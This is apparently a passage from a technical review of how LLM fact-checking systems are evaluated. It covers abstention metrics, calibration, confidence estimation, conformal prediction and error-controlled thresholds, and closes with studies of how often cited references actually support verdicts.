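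The area under the risk–coverage curve has a related weakness, because it depends heavily on where each error falls in the ranking. With 95 claims, an error in the middle of the ranking adds about 0.007 to the area, while an error at the top adds 0.054, three times the total area for Yang's system. This is why the direct-answer system, with three errors, has a lower (better) area than the web-search system, with two (0.0048 versus 0.0082), although Yang describes web search as best on all the uncertainty measures.

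Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose counting errors at each threshold as a share of all claims instead of answered claims. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, is half the chance that two randomly drawn verdicts are both wrong, or that one is wrong and has higher confidence than the other, which is right. With this measure, moving an error from the middle of the confidence ranking to the top doubles its weight instead of multiplying it by seven. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, the new measure changed the top three on five of them. In one example they examined, the most confident errors were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled images. Fact-checking labels are often disputable too, so one bad label could decide which of two verdict systems has the smaller area.

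A developer who plans to publish only the most confident verdicts may want confident errors to count heavily. In that case, reporting the risk at the planned coverage is clearer than reporting an average over thresholds that nobody will use.

**Small samples** can make all these distinctions pointless. With 87 right verdicts out of 89, a 95 per cent confidence interval for selective accuracy runs from about 92 to 99 per cent. The interval for web search is almost the same. To distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 4 per cent reliably, an evaluator would need about 1,100 decisive verdicts from each system, or fewer if both judge the same claims and tend to make the same mistakes. (This assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.)

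Evaluators should sample rare labels separately, because a random sample may contain too few of them to measure abstention precisely. A random 500 claims from AVeriTeC would include only about 31 labelled "not enough evidence". If a system abstained on 80 per cent of those, the margin of error on that rate would be about 14 percentage points either way.

### What an evaluation should report

Most developers report very little about their models' confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public documents for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They propose adding a calibration score to every benchmark table. That would be an improvement, but if the score were expected calibration error, a developer could do well by giving every answer the same confidence.

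The most useful addition for verdict systems is the five counts in the invented example: right verdicts, wrong verdicts and abstentions on settled claims, and decisive verdicts and abstentions on unsettled ones. Readers can use these to calculate coverage, selective accuracy, recall, precision and over-abstention, and to apply their own penalties. The evaluator should list policy refusals and technical failures separately. If the dataset has no unsettled claims, as in Yang's test, the evaluator should state that the test cannot measure under-abstention on them.

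The evaluator must also specify whether "settled" means settled by the packet or by the reference label. A claim may have a decisive label even though the search returned nothing useful, in which case abstaining is correct given the packet but counts as an error against the label. Reporting results against both would separate the judge's mistakes from search failures. One practical way to do this is to give the judge a packet with known contents. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tests each claim once with the annotated evidence in the packet and once with only unrelated passages. With only unrelated passages, its systems still gave decisive verdicts, which the packet could not support, on 7 to 14 per cent of claims.

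Calibration results should cover decisive verdicts only and include the Brier score, the binning method and the number of verdicts in each bin. If the system attaches a confidence to its abstentions, the report should explain what that number means. To show how well the system chooses which claims to decide, the report needs a risk–coverage curve, or at least the coverage at a stated error limit. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) uses the latter for automatic marking of students' answers. Making the system guess after each abstention would complete the curve and show how many errors the abstentions prevented. The report should compare any baseline that always answers with the abstaining system at the same coverage.

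All of these figures need confidence intervals. A common method, the bootstrap, recalculates a score on many random resamples of the test set. Resampling should keep related claims together, as *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* does with answers by the same student. Many FEVER claims are variants of one another, so treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

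## Estimating confidence and setting a threshold

To set a threshold, a developer needs a confidence score for each verdict. The score can come from the model's token probabilities, a confidence figure in its output, its internal activity, the consistency of its repeated answers, or the evidence itself. None of these scores can be read directly as the probability that the verdict is right, so the developer also needs to test the system on labelled claims to find a threshold with a known error rate.

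### Token probabilities, stated figures and probes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the judge has to answer "True" or "False", the program can read the probabilities at that point. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true", do the same for "false", and use the difference as the measure of certainty. Totals of 0.70 and 0.25 give a certainty of 0.45.

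If the two most likely tokens mean the same verdict, certainty is instead set to 1, which can badly overstate it. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21. The two verdicts total 0.55 and 0.45, only 0.10 apart, but the rule gives a certainty of 1.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to collect, though they aren't available for some commercial models. They also describe only the next token, so a judge that has just written a paragraph arguing for "refuted" will usually give that word a probability close to 1, even if the argument is weak.

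Any model can be asked to state its confidence, but the figures are usually too high. Dai and Wang, for example, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reported complete confidence in most of its answers. Wang and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 39 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence on the HoVER dataset.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a claim. The simplest kind averages those numbers separately for statements known to be true and statements known to be false, then checks which average a new claim's numbers are closer to. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, lists three that use these internal numbers to decide when to search, on the theory that they reflect the model's confidence more faithfully than its text does.

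Probes need labelled statements and access to the model's internals. A probe trained on true and false statements will assign a probability of truth even to a claim that nobody can settle, unless its developer adds a third class. Even a good probe may be detecting what the model learned about the claim in training rather than whether the evidence packet is sufficient.

### Asking the same question ten times

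Another approach is to run the judge several times and count the answers. Nine "supported" verdicts and one "refuted" would give a confidence of 0.9 in "supported". When answers are free text, the program must first group those with the same meaning. It can then calculate semantic entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is zero when all answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups.

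*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much error repeated prompting can miss. The team, led from Washington State University, asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true or false, using an identical prompt ten times. They judged the answers against whether the published study had supported the hypothesis.

| | GPT-3.5, mid-2024 | GPT-5 mini, mid-2025 |
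|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Answers differed | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

If GPT-5 mini had abstained whenever its repeated answers to a hypothesis differed, it would have given verdicts on 86.8 per cent of the hypotheses and been right on 84 per cent of those, only four percentage points above its average accuracy. Abstaining on the rest would have been reasonable, because the model was right only a little over half the time when its answers differed. But about one in six of the unanimous verdicts was still wrong, because repetition can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

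Most of those errors probably came from a tendency to answer "true". The model averaged 80 per cent overall but only 16.4 per cent on unsupported hypotheses, which is possible only if at least 76 per cent of the hypotheses were supported. A program that always printed "true" would therefore have scored at least 76 per cent.

HealthDay (2026) reported the result as a grade of 60 per cent for judging scientific or medical claims, but the hypotheses were about business. The 60 per cent comes from rescaling the 80 per cent so that a coin toss scores zero. If always answering "true" scored zero instead, the model would get at most about 16 per cent. The model also had no evidence to read and no option to abstain, so the study tests memory and guesswork more than fact-checking. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis can be true even if one study failed to support it.

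Comparing answers from different models may catch errors that one model repeats. *Deep Research* describes a method called Rowen that compares answers across several models and languages and starts a search when the answers disagree. Rowen will still miss mistakes that the models share, which is a real risk when they were trained on much the same text.

### Using confidence to decide when to search

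Wang and colleagues combine token certainty with a consistency score. The model writes several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. A second model, trained to detect contradictions between sentences, compares explanations across the two groups. Consistency is 1 minus the average probability of contradiction. A model that has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital should name it even when told to assume the capital is Sydney, so its explanations will be consistent.

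A low rate of contradiction can also come from vague explanations, as in the paper's own example of weak consistency. One explanation is that people often mistake Sydney for the capital, and the other is that Canberra is the capital. These are compatible, so the formula should rate them as highly consistent. Conversely, a model that argues for whichever side it is given will get a low score even on facts it would otherwise get right.

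The two scores, each with a cut-off, decide what the system does next:

| Certainty | Consistency | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer from memory |
| High | Low | Search on the point where the explanations conflict most |
| Low | High | Ask the model what information is missing, then search for it |
| Low | Low | Search repeatedly, checking after each round whether the evidence is enough |

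Combining the scores improved calibration. The expected calibration error fell from 39 to 21 points for GPT-4o-mini on HoVER, and from 24 to 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. These are large improvements, but a confidence score that is off by 21 points on average is a poor basis for a threshold calculated from how bad each outcome would be.

The verdicts improved too, though less evenly. With GPT-4o, the F1 score on HoVER's false claims was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for FIRE, a system that uses stated confidence to decide when to search. Wang and colleagues report this as a 15.2 per cent gain, but another baseline, SAFE, scored higher than FIRE, at 0.68. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, FIRE did slightly better on the same claims, at 0.73 against 0.70.

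The system never abstains, even after its longest search, so a developer would have to add a test of whether the evidence was sufficient. The route in the first row of the table is also risky, because when the model is confidently and consistently wrong about a claim, the system skips the search that might have corrected it. That route also doesn't suit a system that promises sources, but the other three are a sensible way to divide up a search budget.

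### Confidence taken from the evidence

A system can instead measure how strongly the evidence favours one side. The scientific fact-checker built by Abdaljalil and colleagues splits each claim into minimal conditions and scores how strongly each evidence sentence supports or contradicts each condition. For each condition, it subtracts the highest contradiction score from the highest support score to get a margin. Its confidence is the largest absolute margin among the conditions it classes as critical.

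Setting confidence to the largest margin between support and contradiction scores hides gaps in the evidence. Suppose the critical conditions for the bus claim are that the lanes opened and that journey times fell by 20 per cent. If the packet scores 0.95 for support and 0.05 for contradiction on the opening, but 0.10 for both on journey times, confidence is 0.90 even though the packet doesn't settle the main point, whether journey times fell. A margin near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean strong evidence on both sides or none on either. Keeping the two scores separate would distinguish these cases. Agreement between sources is weak evidence if they copied one another.

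Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the method with six language models and concluded that abstaining on low-confidence answers sharply reduces errors. But on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, all six models had a higher error rate when the system answered 80 or 90 per cent of questions than when it answered all of them. With GPT-4o-mini, the error rate rose from 51.5 per cent at full coverage to 54.2 at 90 per cent and 56.0 at 80 per cent. The fifth of answers with the lowest confidence must have had an error rate of about 34 per cent, so the system was withholding answers that were more often correct than the ones it gave.

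On SciFact, the error rate did fall, from about 60 per cent to 51 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. But a version with the evidence check switched off, which always answers "not enough information", scored 100 per cent, which is possible only if every claim tested had that reference label. SciFact also contains supported and refuted claims, so this looks like a mistake in sampling or labelling. The full system therefore gave a supported or refuted verdict on about 60 per cent of claims labelled as lacking evidence, and the test can't measure how well it chooses between those two verdicts.

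### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a rule with a guaranteed error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated. It returns a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at least, say, 90 per cent of the time.

The developer starts with calibration claims, which have known labels and were not used to build the system. For each one, the program calculates a score for how badly the correct label fits the judge's output. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the judge gave to that label, so a correct label with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.2. The program then sorts the scores.

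The scores of the *n* calibration claims are sorted from smallest to largest. For a target error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 claims and a 10 per cent target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new claim, the program scores every possible label and keeps those at or below the cut-off.

The guarantee depends on the new claim being the same kind of claim as the other 99. The score of its correct label is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted together. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the correct label.

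If the 90th smallest score is 0.65, the program keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.35. When a judge gives "true" 0.80 and "false" 0.20, only "true" stays in the set, and the system can publish it as the verdict. When the judge gives them 0.58 and 0.42, both labels stay. That set is certain to contain the right answer but doesn't help anyone choose between the two, so it acts as an abstention. If the score cut-off were low enough, some sets could be empty, and the system would have to abstain on those too.

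If "not enough information" is one of the labels, the sets can distinguish two kinds of doubt. A set with only that label is a confident judgement that the evidence doesn't settle the claim. A set with both "supported" and "refuted" means the judge can't choose between them.

The guarantee covers all the sets together, which is easy to misread. Imagine 1,000 claims, half of which get both labels:

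| Set | Claims | Contains the correct label | Misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| One label | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

The overall error rate is 10 per cent, as promised. But sets with both labels can't be wrong, so all 100 errors are among the 500 published verdicts, and a reader who sees only those faces an error rate of 20 per cent. (The 90 per cent is coverage in the conformal sense; only 50 per cent of the claims get a decisive verdict.)

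The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 claims, the true rate at which the system misses the correct label varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky developer could have a system that misses it 14 per cent of the time. More calibration claims reduce this variation.

Nechita's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Conformal Prediction for Complex Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (2026), applied the method to more than 10,000 claims checked by the American website PolitiFact between 2007 and January 2026. Nechita used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, and compared three ways of scoring how badly a rating fits. At the 90 per cent level, the sets typically contained both true and false ratings when the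 models were given only the claim. The sets were much smaller when the models were also given PolitiFact's article on the claim, and Nechita judges them small enough to help a human fact-checker.

The result without the article is more useful, because a working system has to judge a claim before anyone has written that article. The article is also unusually helpful evidence, since it contains the reasoning behind the rating that the model has to predict. Without it, the models couldn't reliably tell true claims from false ones, even though much of PolitiFact's archive is older than the models and they may well have been trained on some of the verdicts.

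### Controlling errors among published verdicts

A developer who wants to limit errors among published verdicts has to control the error rate of those verdicts directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to do this for question answering. The method runs a model on labelled questions and records an uncertainty score for each answer. For each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for chance variation in the sample. It chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit at or below the target.

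Suppose a threshold accepts 200 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5 per cent, but the true rate could be higher. One formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, sets an upper limit by adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate, where *n* is the number of accepted answers and δ is the chance of setting the limit too low. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 13.7 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives a limit of a little over 8 per cent. If the target is an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the threshold passes only with the Clopper–Pearson method.

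Strict error targets need a lot of labelled data. Even if every accepted answer is right, the Clopper–Pearson method needs 59 such answers to certify an error rate of at most 5 per cent and 299 to certify at most 1 per cent, again with δ = 0.05.

The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, using semantic entropy and the Clopper–Pearson limit. When the model answered every question, it got 27.1 per cent wrong.

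| Target error rate | Actual error rate | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 39.1% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 87.4% |

The method can't make up for a weak model. Vicuna-7B, an older model that got 41 per cent of the questions wrong, never reached the 5 per cent target in 100 random splits of the data. The procedure then reports that the target can't be met, which is better than setting a threshold that only seems safe.

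This guarantee is also limited, because finding no threshold counts as a success. For Vicuna-13B, a threshold for the 5 per cent target was found in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the error rate in those averaged 5.5 per cent. The model probably did unusually well on the calibration questions in those splits. A developer should not trust a threshold if one can be found for only a few samples.

The proof also doesn't quite cover the experiments. It requires a list of thresholds chosen in advance and divides δ among them, since each extra threshold is another chance to pass by luck. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the calibration data and used the full δ each time. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failure, while their algorithm continues. The results are still encouraging evidence that the approach works on ordinary questions.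 Nobody has shown that it works as well on claims with retrieved evidence, where retrieval can also fail.

### Breaking news and new topics

All these guarantees assume that the calibration claims and the new claims are exchangeable, meaning they could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. Breaking news violates this assumption because the model's training data doesn't cover the event, early reports copy one another, and the documents that would settle the claim may not exist yet. A score that indicated a verdict was probably right for older claims can therefore be much less reliable for breaking news.

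A change in the mix of topics alone can push the error rate above the target used to set the threshold. Suppose 5 per cent of published verdicts are wrong on established topics and 30 per cent on breaking news. If breaking news makes up a tenth of the published verdicts during calibration, the overall error rate is 7.5 per cent, below a target of 10 per cent. In the week of a flood or an election, breaking news might make up half of the published verdicts, and the error rate would rise to 17.5 per cent with the same system and threshold.

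One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each topic. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (2025) proposes a method for answers based on retrieved documents, with a guarantee that holds within each of several subject areas. This prevents good results in one area from offsetting bad ones in another, but each area needs its own calibration data, which a new topic lacks.

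Developers can recalibrate on recent claims, and statisticians have extended conformal prediction to data that change over time, but labels for recent claims are hard to get. Fact-checkers take days or weeks to settle a hard claim, so the first labels on a new event will mostly be for easy claims, and a threshold based on them will be too lax. Until enough labels exist, sending verdicts on new events to a person is safer than relying on the old threshold.

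Changes to the system, like changes in the news, make the old calibration unreliable. Dong and Shinnou assume a fixed model with fixed settings, so a developer who replaces the judge or the search engine has to calibrate again, even if the new version is more accurate.

### A less specific claim instead of silence

When a system can't support a precise statement, it may still be able to support a weaker one. For long answers, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful statements until the rest meets a correctness target. They report guarantees of 80 to 90 per cent while keeping most of the original text. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) argues that the basic method also deletes many true statements. The method typically scores each calibration answer by its worst case, such as the false statement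 with the highest confidence, so a few confident errors can raise the threshold for all other statements.

Deletion doesn't help when the answer is a single statement, so Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make the statement vaguer. They ask a model the same question 100 times and group the answers by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they add the groups closest to it in meaning. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. A language model then writes a statement that covers the chosen answers and excludes the others. Finally, they use labelled questions to find how broad the statements must be to reach the target accuracy.

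One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's most common answer was Kyiv, which is wrong. A broader version, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, is also wrong. The next version, a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine, is correct.

Jiang and colleagues report that this lets a small model, Llama-3-8B, beat GPT-4o's 38.2 per cent accuracy on SimpleQA. The comparison favours the small model, since GPT-4o had to give exact answers. The method also beat abstention by a wide margin on SimpleQA, but the researchers matched the share of questions that abstention left unanswered with the share of sampled answers that the method's statements covered. Those are different kinds of loss, and a reader might not consider them equal. The researchers also found that the statements became steadily less informative as they became more accurate.

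A verdict system can borrow the idea but not the whole method, which draws its alternatives from the model's memory. The system would have to take the weaker statement from the evidence packet and test separately whether the evidence is sufficient to support it. Its job is still to judge the original claim, and a verdict on the weaker statement alone could mislead readers. Suppose the bus claim doesn't specify which routes it covers. The operator's 20 per cent and the council's 8 per cent then leave the claim unsettled, but both support the weaker statement that journey times fell. If the system printed only "supported" beside the weaker statement, many readers would think the evidence supported the 20 per cent figure. It should label the original claim "not enough information" and add that both sources found shorter journeys.

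## Requiring cited references for every verdict

The weaker statement that bus journeys got shorter is fairly safe to publish, because readers can find it in both the operator's press release and the council's count. Some developers require similar support for every verdict, so their systems must answer "not enough information" unless they can cite a passage that backs "supported" or "refuted". This rule blocks some false verdicts and withholds some correct ones. How many of each depends on what the program checks about each reference.

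### Four properties of a reference

A good reference has four properties. Existence means the source is real and a reader can open it. Quotation accuracy means the quoted words appear in the source. Citation support means the cited passage establishes the statement that cites it. Faithfulness means the passage actually led the model to its verdict.

Suppose a system reads the bus claim as a claim about all routes, labels it "supported", and quotes the press release: "journey times are down 20 per cent". (The wording is invented, like the rest of the example.)

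| Property | How to test it | Result for the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open the link | Passes |
| Quotation accuracy | Search the page for the quoted words | Passes |
| Citation support | Compare the passage with the whole claim | Fails, because the figure is for one route |
| Faithfulness | Change or remove the passage and run the model again | Unknown without the experiment |

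A program can easily check that a cited source exists and that a quotation is accurate, but neither check would reveal the problem here. The citation may even be faithful, if the model read the press release but overlooked the limit to one route.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) shows how a citation can support an answer without being faithful. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing answers from retrieved documents.) A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer from memory and then look for a document that supports the answer. If the document states that Berlin is the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful, because the model didn't use the document to produce the answer. If the document only mentions Berlin, the citation is also incorrect.

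### How often citations fail

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with links. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their links and fetched the pages. A language model then judged whether each page was about the same subject as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. These are the results for four of the models:

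| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Readers who open a link and skim the page will therefore miss most of the failures. However, the method probably overstates the number of failures. It compared each sentence with one source at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two sources could fail against both. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them.

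The same weakness affects the study's most striking result. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Their explanation, information overload, is plausible, but a report based on more sources probably also has more sentences that combine them, and the scoring penalises those sentences.

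The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, first published by The New York Times in 2026, describes a test of the AI summaries above Google's search results. Oumi, a start-up that sells software for this kind of checking, tested the summaries on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85 to 91 per cent, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37 to 56 per cent.

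One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The summary gave 1987 and linked to three pages. One had no date, one was vague, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both 1986 and 1987. A newspaper report from the time shows that the museum opened in 1986.

The 56 per cent figure is strict because one unsupported detail fails an answer, even if the question did not ask for it. When Oumi counted individual statements instead, it found that the cited sources supported 67 per cent. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. Errors in the reference answers weaken the accuracy figures more than the support figures, which compare each summary with its own sources. The objection about unrepresentative questions applies to both.

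News assistants also get quotations wrong. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, they judged 12 per cent to have significant errors in the quotations. Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions", but the BBC article it cited had "savage pay cuts". ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky. Searching the source for the quoted words would not catch this error, because the words were there.

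Results from other tests of citation support have varied widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 68 per cent in three AI search engines. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The tests' questions and scoring methods differ too much to rank the systems across them. Even at 94 per cent accuracy, a report with 50 citations would contain about three inaccurate ones.

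### The case for the rule

The strongest reason to require a supporting passage is that it lets readers check the verdict without having to trust the system or repeat the search. The rule also blocks verdicts that come only from memory or guesswork. Assistants rarely decline to answer on their own. In the EBU and BBC study, they declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. A saved passage also helps developers work out whether the search or the judge caused an error.

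The false bus verdict would pass a rule that requires only a working link and an accurate quotation. The program also has to check whether the cited source supports the verdict, and that check is sometimes wrong.

Some sound verdicts don't rest on any single passage. For example, the evidence against the claim that India's central bank had banned a banknote was that the bank's website carried no such announcement. Similarly, a percentage calculated from two documents may not appear in either one. A sensible version of the rule would accept a documented search or calculation as a reference, provided readers can repeat it.

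### What four checks did to 293 verdicts

Pavlíček and colleagues' program checked each verdict and replaced any that failed a check with "not enough information". They measured the effect of such a rule by recording each verdict before and after the program checked it. These results come from the small collections of annotated evidence.

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stance | At least one passage that the judge marked as agreeing with its verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more |
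| Coverage | For "supported", the judge's statement that the evidence covers what the claim asserts |
| Conflict | A "conflicting evidence" verdict when passages point both ways, and only then |
| Attribution | If the claim contains wording such as "said" or "announced", a second model call confirming that the passages establish who said what and when |

The checks changed 24 of the 293 verdicts to "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues call a change harmful if the judge's original verdict was right, beneficial if "not enough information" was right, and neutral if both were wrong.

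| Check | Changed | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Correct verdicts rose from 80 to 81 on FEVER, stayed at 69 on FEVER 2.0 and fell from 71 to 65 on AVeriTeC, where nine changes were harmful and three were beneficial. If both kinds were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven, so this run alone is weak evidence. With the full web collections for the same claims, the split was 14 to 1, which is very unlikely to be chance.

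Accuracy is a harsh measure of the checks because it treats replacing a wrong verdict with an abstention as neutral. That change is an improvement whenever a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict. Of the 24 verdicts that the checks removed, 14 were wrong. If a wrong verdict has a penalty of 1 and every abstention has the same smaller penalty, removing all 24 is worthwhile as long as the abstention penalty is below 14/24, or about 0.58.

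By this standard, the stance and conflict checks did well. Six of the nine verdicts that failed the stance check were wrong, as were all five that failed the conflict check. The attribution check removed ten verdicts, nine of them on AVeriTeC. Seven of the ten were right, which is close to the judge's overall accuracy of 71 per cent on AVeriTeC before any checks. Ten cases is a small sample, but there is no sign in it that the attribution check picked out errors better than random choice would have.

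Part of the problem was that a list of reporting verbs triggered the attribution check. The check ran on a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the sentence contained "declared", and on "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program misclassified "states" as a verb. It also accepted only an explicit denial as refuting an attribution, so it blocked refutations that traced a quotation to a satirical site. Developers could fix these faults, which are specific to one design, but in the final accuracy score they looked like excessive caution by the judge.

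### The 33 abstentions on complete evidence

Of the 33 abstentions that the system made with complete evidence in the packet, the checks caused 18 and the judge itself caused 15.

The judge's original verdict was right in ten of the 18. The attribution check removed seven of those ten, and the stance check removed the other three. In two of those three, two passages supported the claim only when read together. The judge had marked each as partial support, so no single passage met the requirement. In the third, the judge had left out its passage assessments.

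In five more of the 18, including the Labor Day claim, the judge entered "supported" although its own reasoning and passage assessments pointed to "refuted". The stance check stopped the system from publishing these false verdicts, but it also meant that the system withheld verdicts on claims it had the information to get right.

The last three of the 18 had a wrong verdict for other reasons, so the checks at least prevented an error.

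The judge itself abstained 15 times, mostly where the annotators made an inference that it did not, such as treating a story's satirical origin as refutation. In two cases it did not read "started living" as "was born", and in another it did not decide whether the rules in the evidence were "very strict". Another search probably wouldn't help in these cases. Instructions that specify which inferences are permitted might, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not test any.

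### Ten judges with the same evidence

The researchers also gave ten judges, from eight model families, identical packets for the 293 claims. Of the 215 claims with a reference label of "supported" or "refuted", the number that ended as "not enough information" ranged from 17 for the 9-billion-parameter model used in the main experiment to 82 for a 30-billion-parameter model. Larger models did not necessarily abstain less, since related models with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on 37 and 28 of these claims.

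Of the 476 such abstentions across all ten judges, 391 were the judges' own verdicts and the checks caused only 85. The abstentions clustered on particular claims. No judge abstained on 76 of the 215 claims, while at least seven judges abstained on 26 others.

This clustering might mean that the judges share a strict standard of proof, or that those packets lacked something important. Pavlíček and colleagues did not trace the reference evidence in these packets, so they do not claim that the 476 abstentions were mistakes. They also ran the comparison with an earlier version of the judge's instructions and without the attribution check, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the main experiment.

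The effect of the checks differed greatly between judges. They gained four correct verdicts for the 9-billion-parameter model but lost 15 for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that often answered "supported" while reporting too little coverage. The coverage check withheld 15 of Muse Glimmer's verdicts, although it had changed nothing in the main experiment. A developer who replaces the judge therefore has to retest the checks, even if the checks' code stays the same.

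### Testing the passage against the whole claim

Pavlíček and colleagues' checks rely heavily on the judge's own assessment of each passage. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) instead use a separate model to test whether the cited text establishes the claim. The model is an entailment classifier, trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Their measure, the Warranted Supports Proportion, is the share of "supported" verdicts whose cited text passes this test. A "supported" verdict without usable cited text counts as a failure.

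A model can have high accuracy even when few of its verdicts pass a citation check. On DP, a dataset whose claims come with several retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B was 67.4 per cent accurate when asked directly for a verdict and a citation, but only 29.7 per cent of its "supported" verdicts passed the check.

A common way to check a claim more closely is to divide it into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence on each part. But every part can have a source even when no document supports the whole claim. In the bus claim, the council's count covers "all routes" and "journey times fell", and the operator's press release covers "20 per cent", but no document supports a 20 per cent cut in journey times on all routes. Dey and Collomosse call this patchwork aggregation.

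Their method, SIFT, adds a step to prevent this. The model copies the exact words that support or contradict each part of the claim, and the program combines these into a provisional verdict. The model then checks again for evidence that establishes or contradicts the claim as a whole, and changes the verdict if necessary. For the bus claim, this second check should reject "supported".

Dividing claims without the second look cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on FEVER from 88.7 to 61.1 per cent, and SIFT brought it back only to 78.7. Over three models and four datasets, SIFT was less accurate than asking directly in eight of the 12 combinations, but in 11 it raised the proportion of "supported" verdicts that passed. Dey and Collomosse argue that some of the lost accuracy came from correct labels with bad citations, which a developer may be glad to lose. They acknowledge that SIFT also misses claims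 the evidence supports.

Dey and Collomosse recommend their measure for comparing systems, not for estimating absolute quality, so the proportion shouldn't be read as the exact share of good citations. On FEVER and SciFact, each claim came with the one sentence annotators had chosen as evidence. Even when the verdict and the reference label were both "supported", the entailment model passed only 58.5 per cent of the verdicts obtained by asking directly, and 79 per cent of those from SIFT. Some of the failures may be due to quotations cut too short, but others are probably the entailment model's mistakes. A pass is more informative, since about 98 per cent of the verdicts that passed had the right label.

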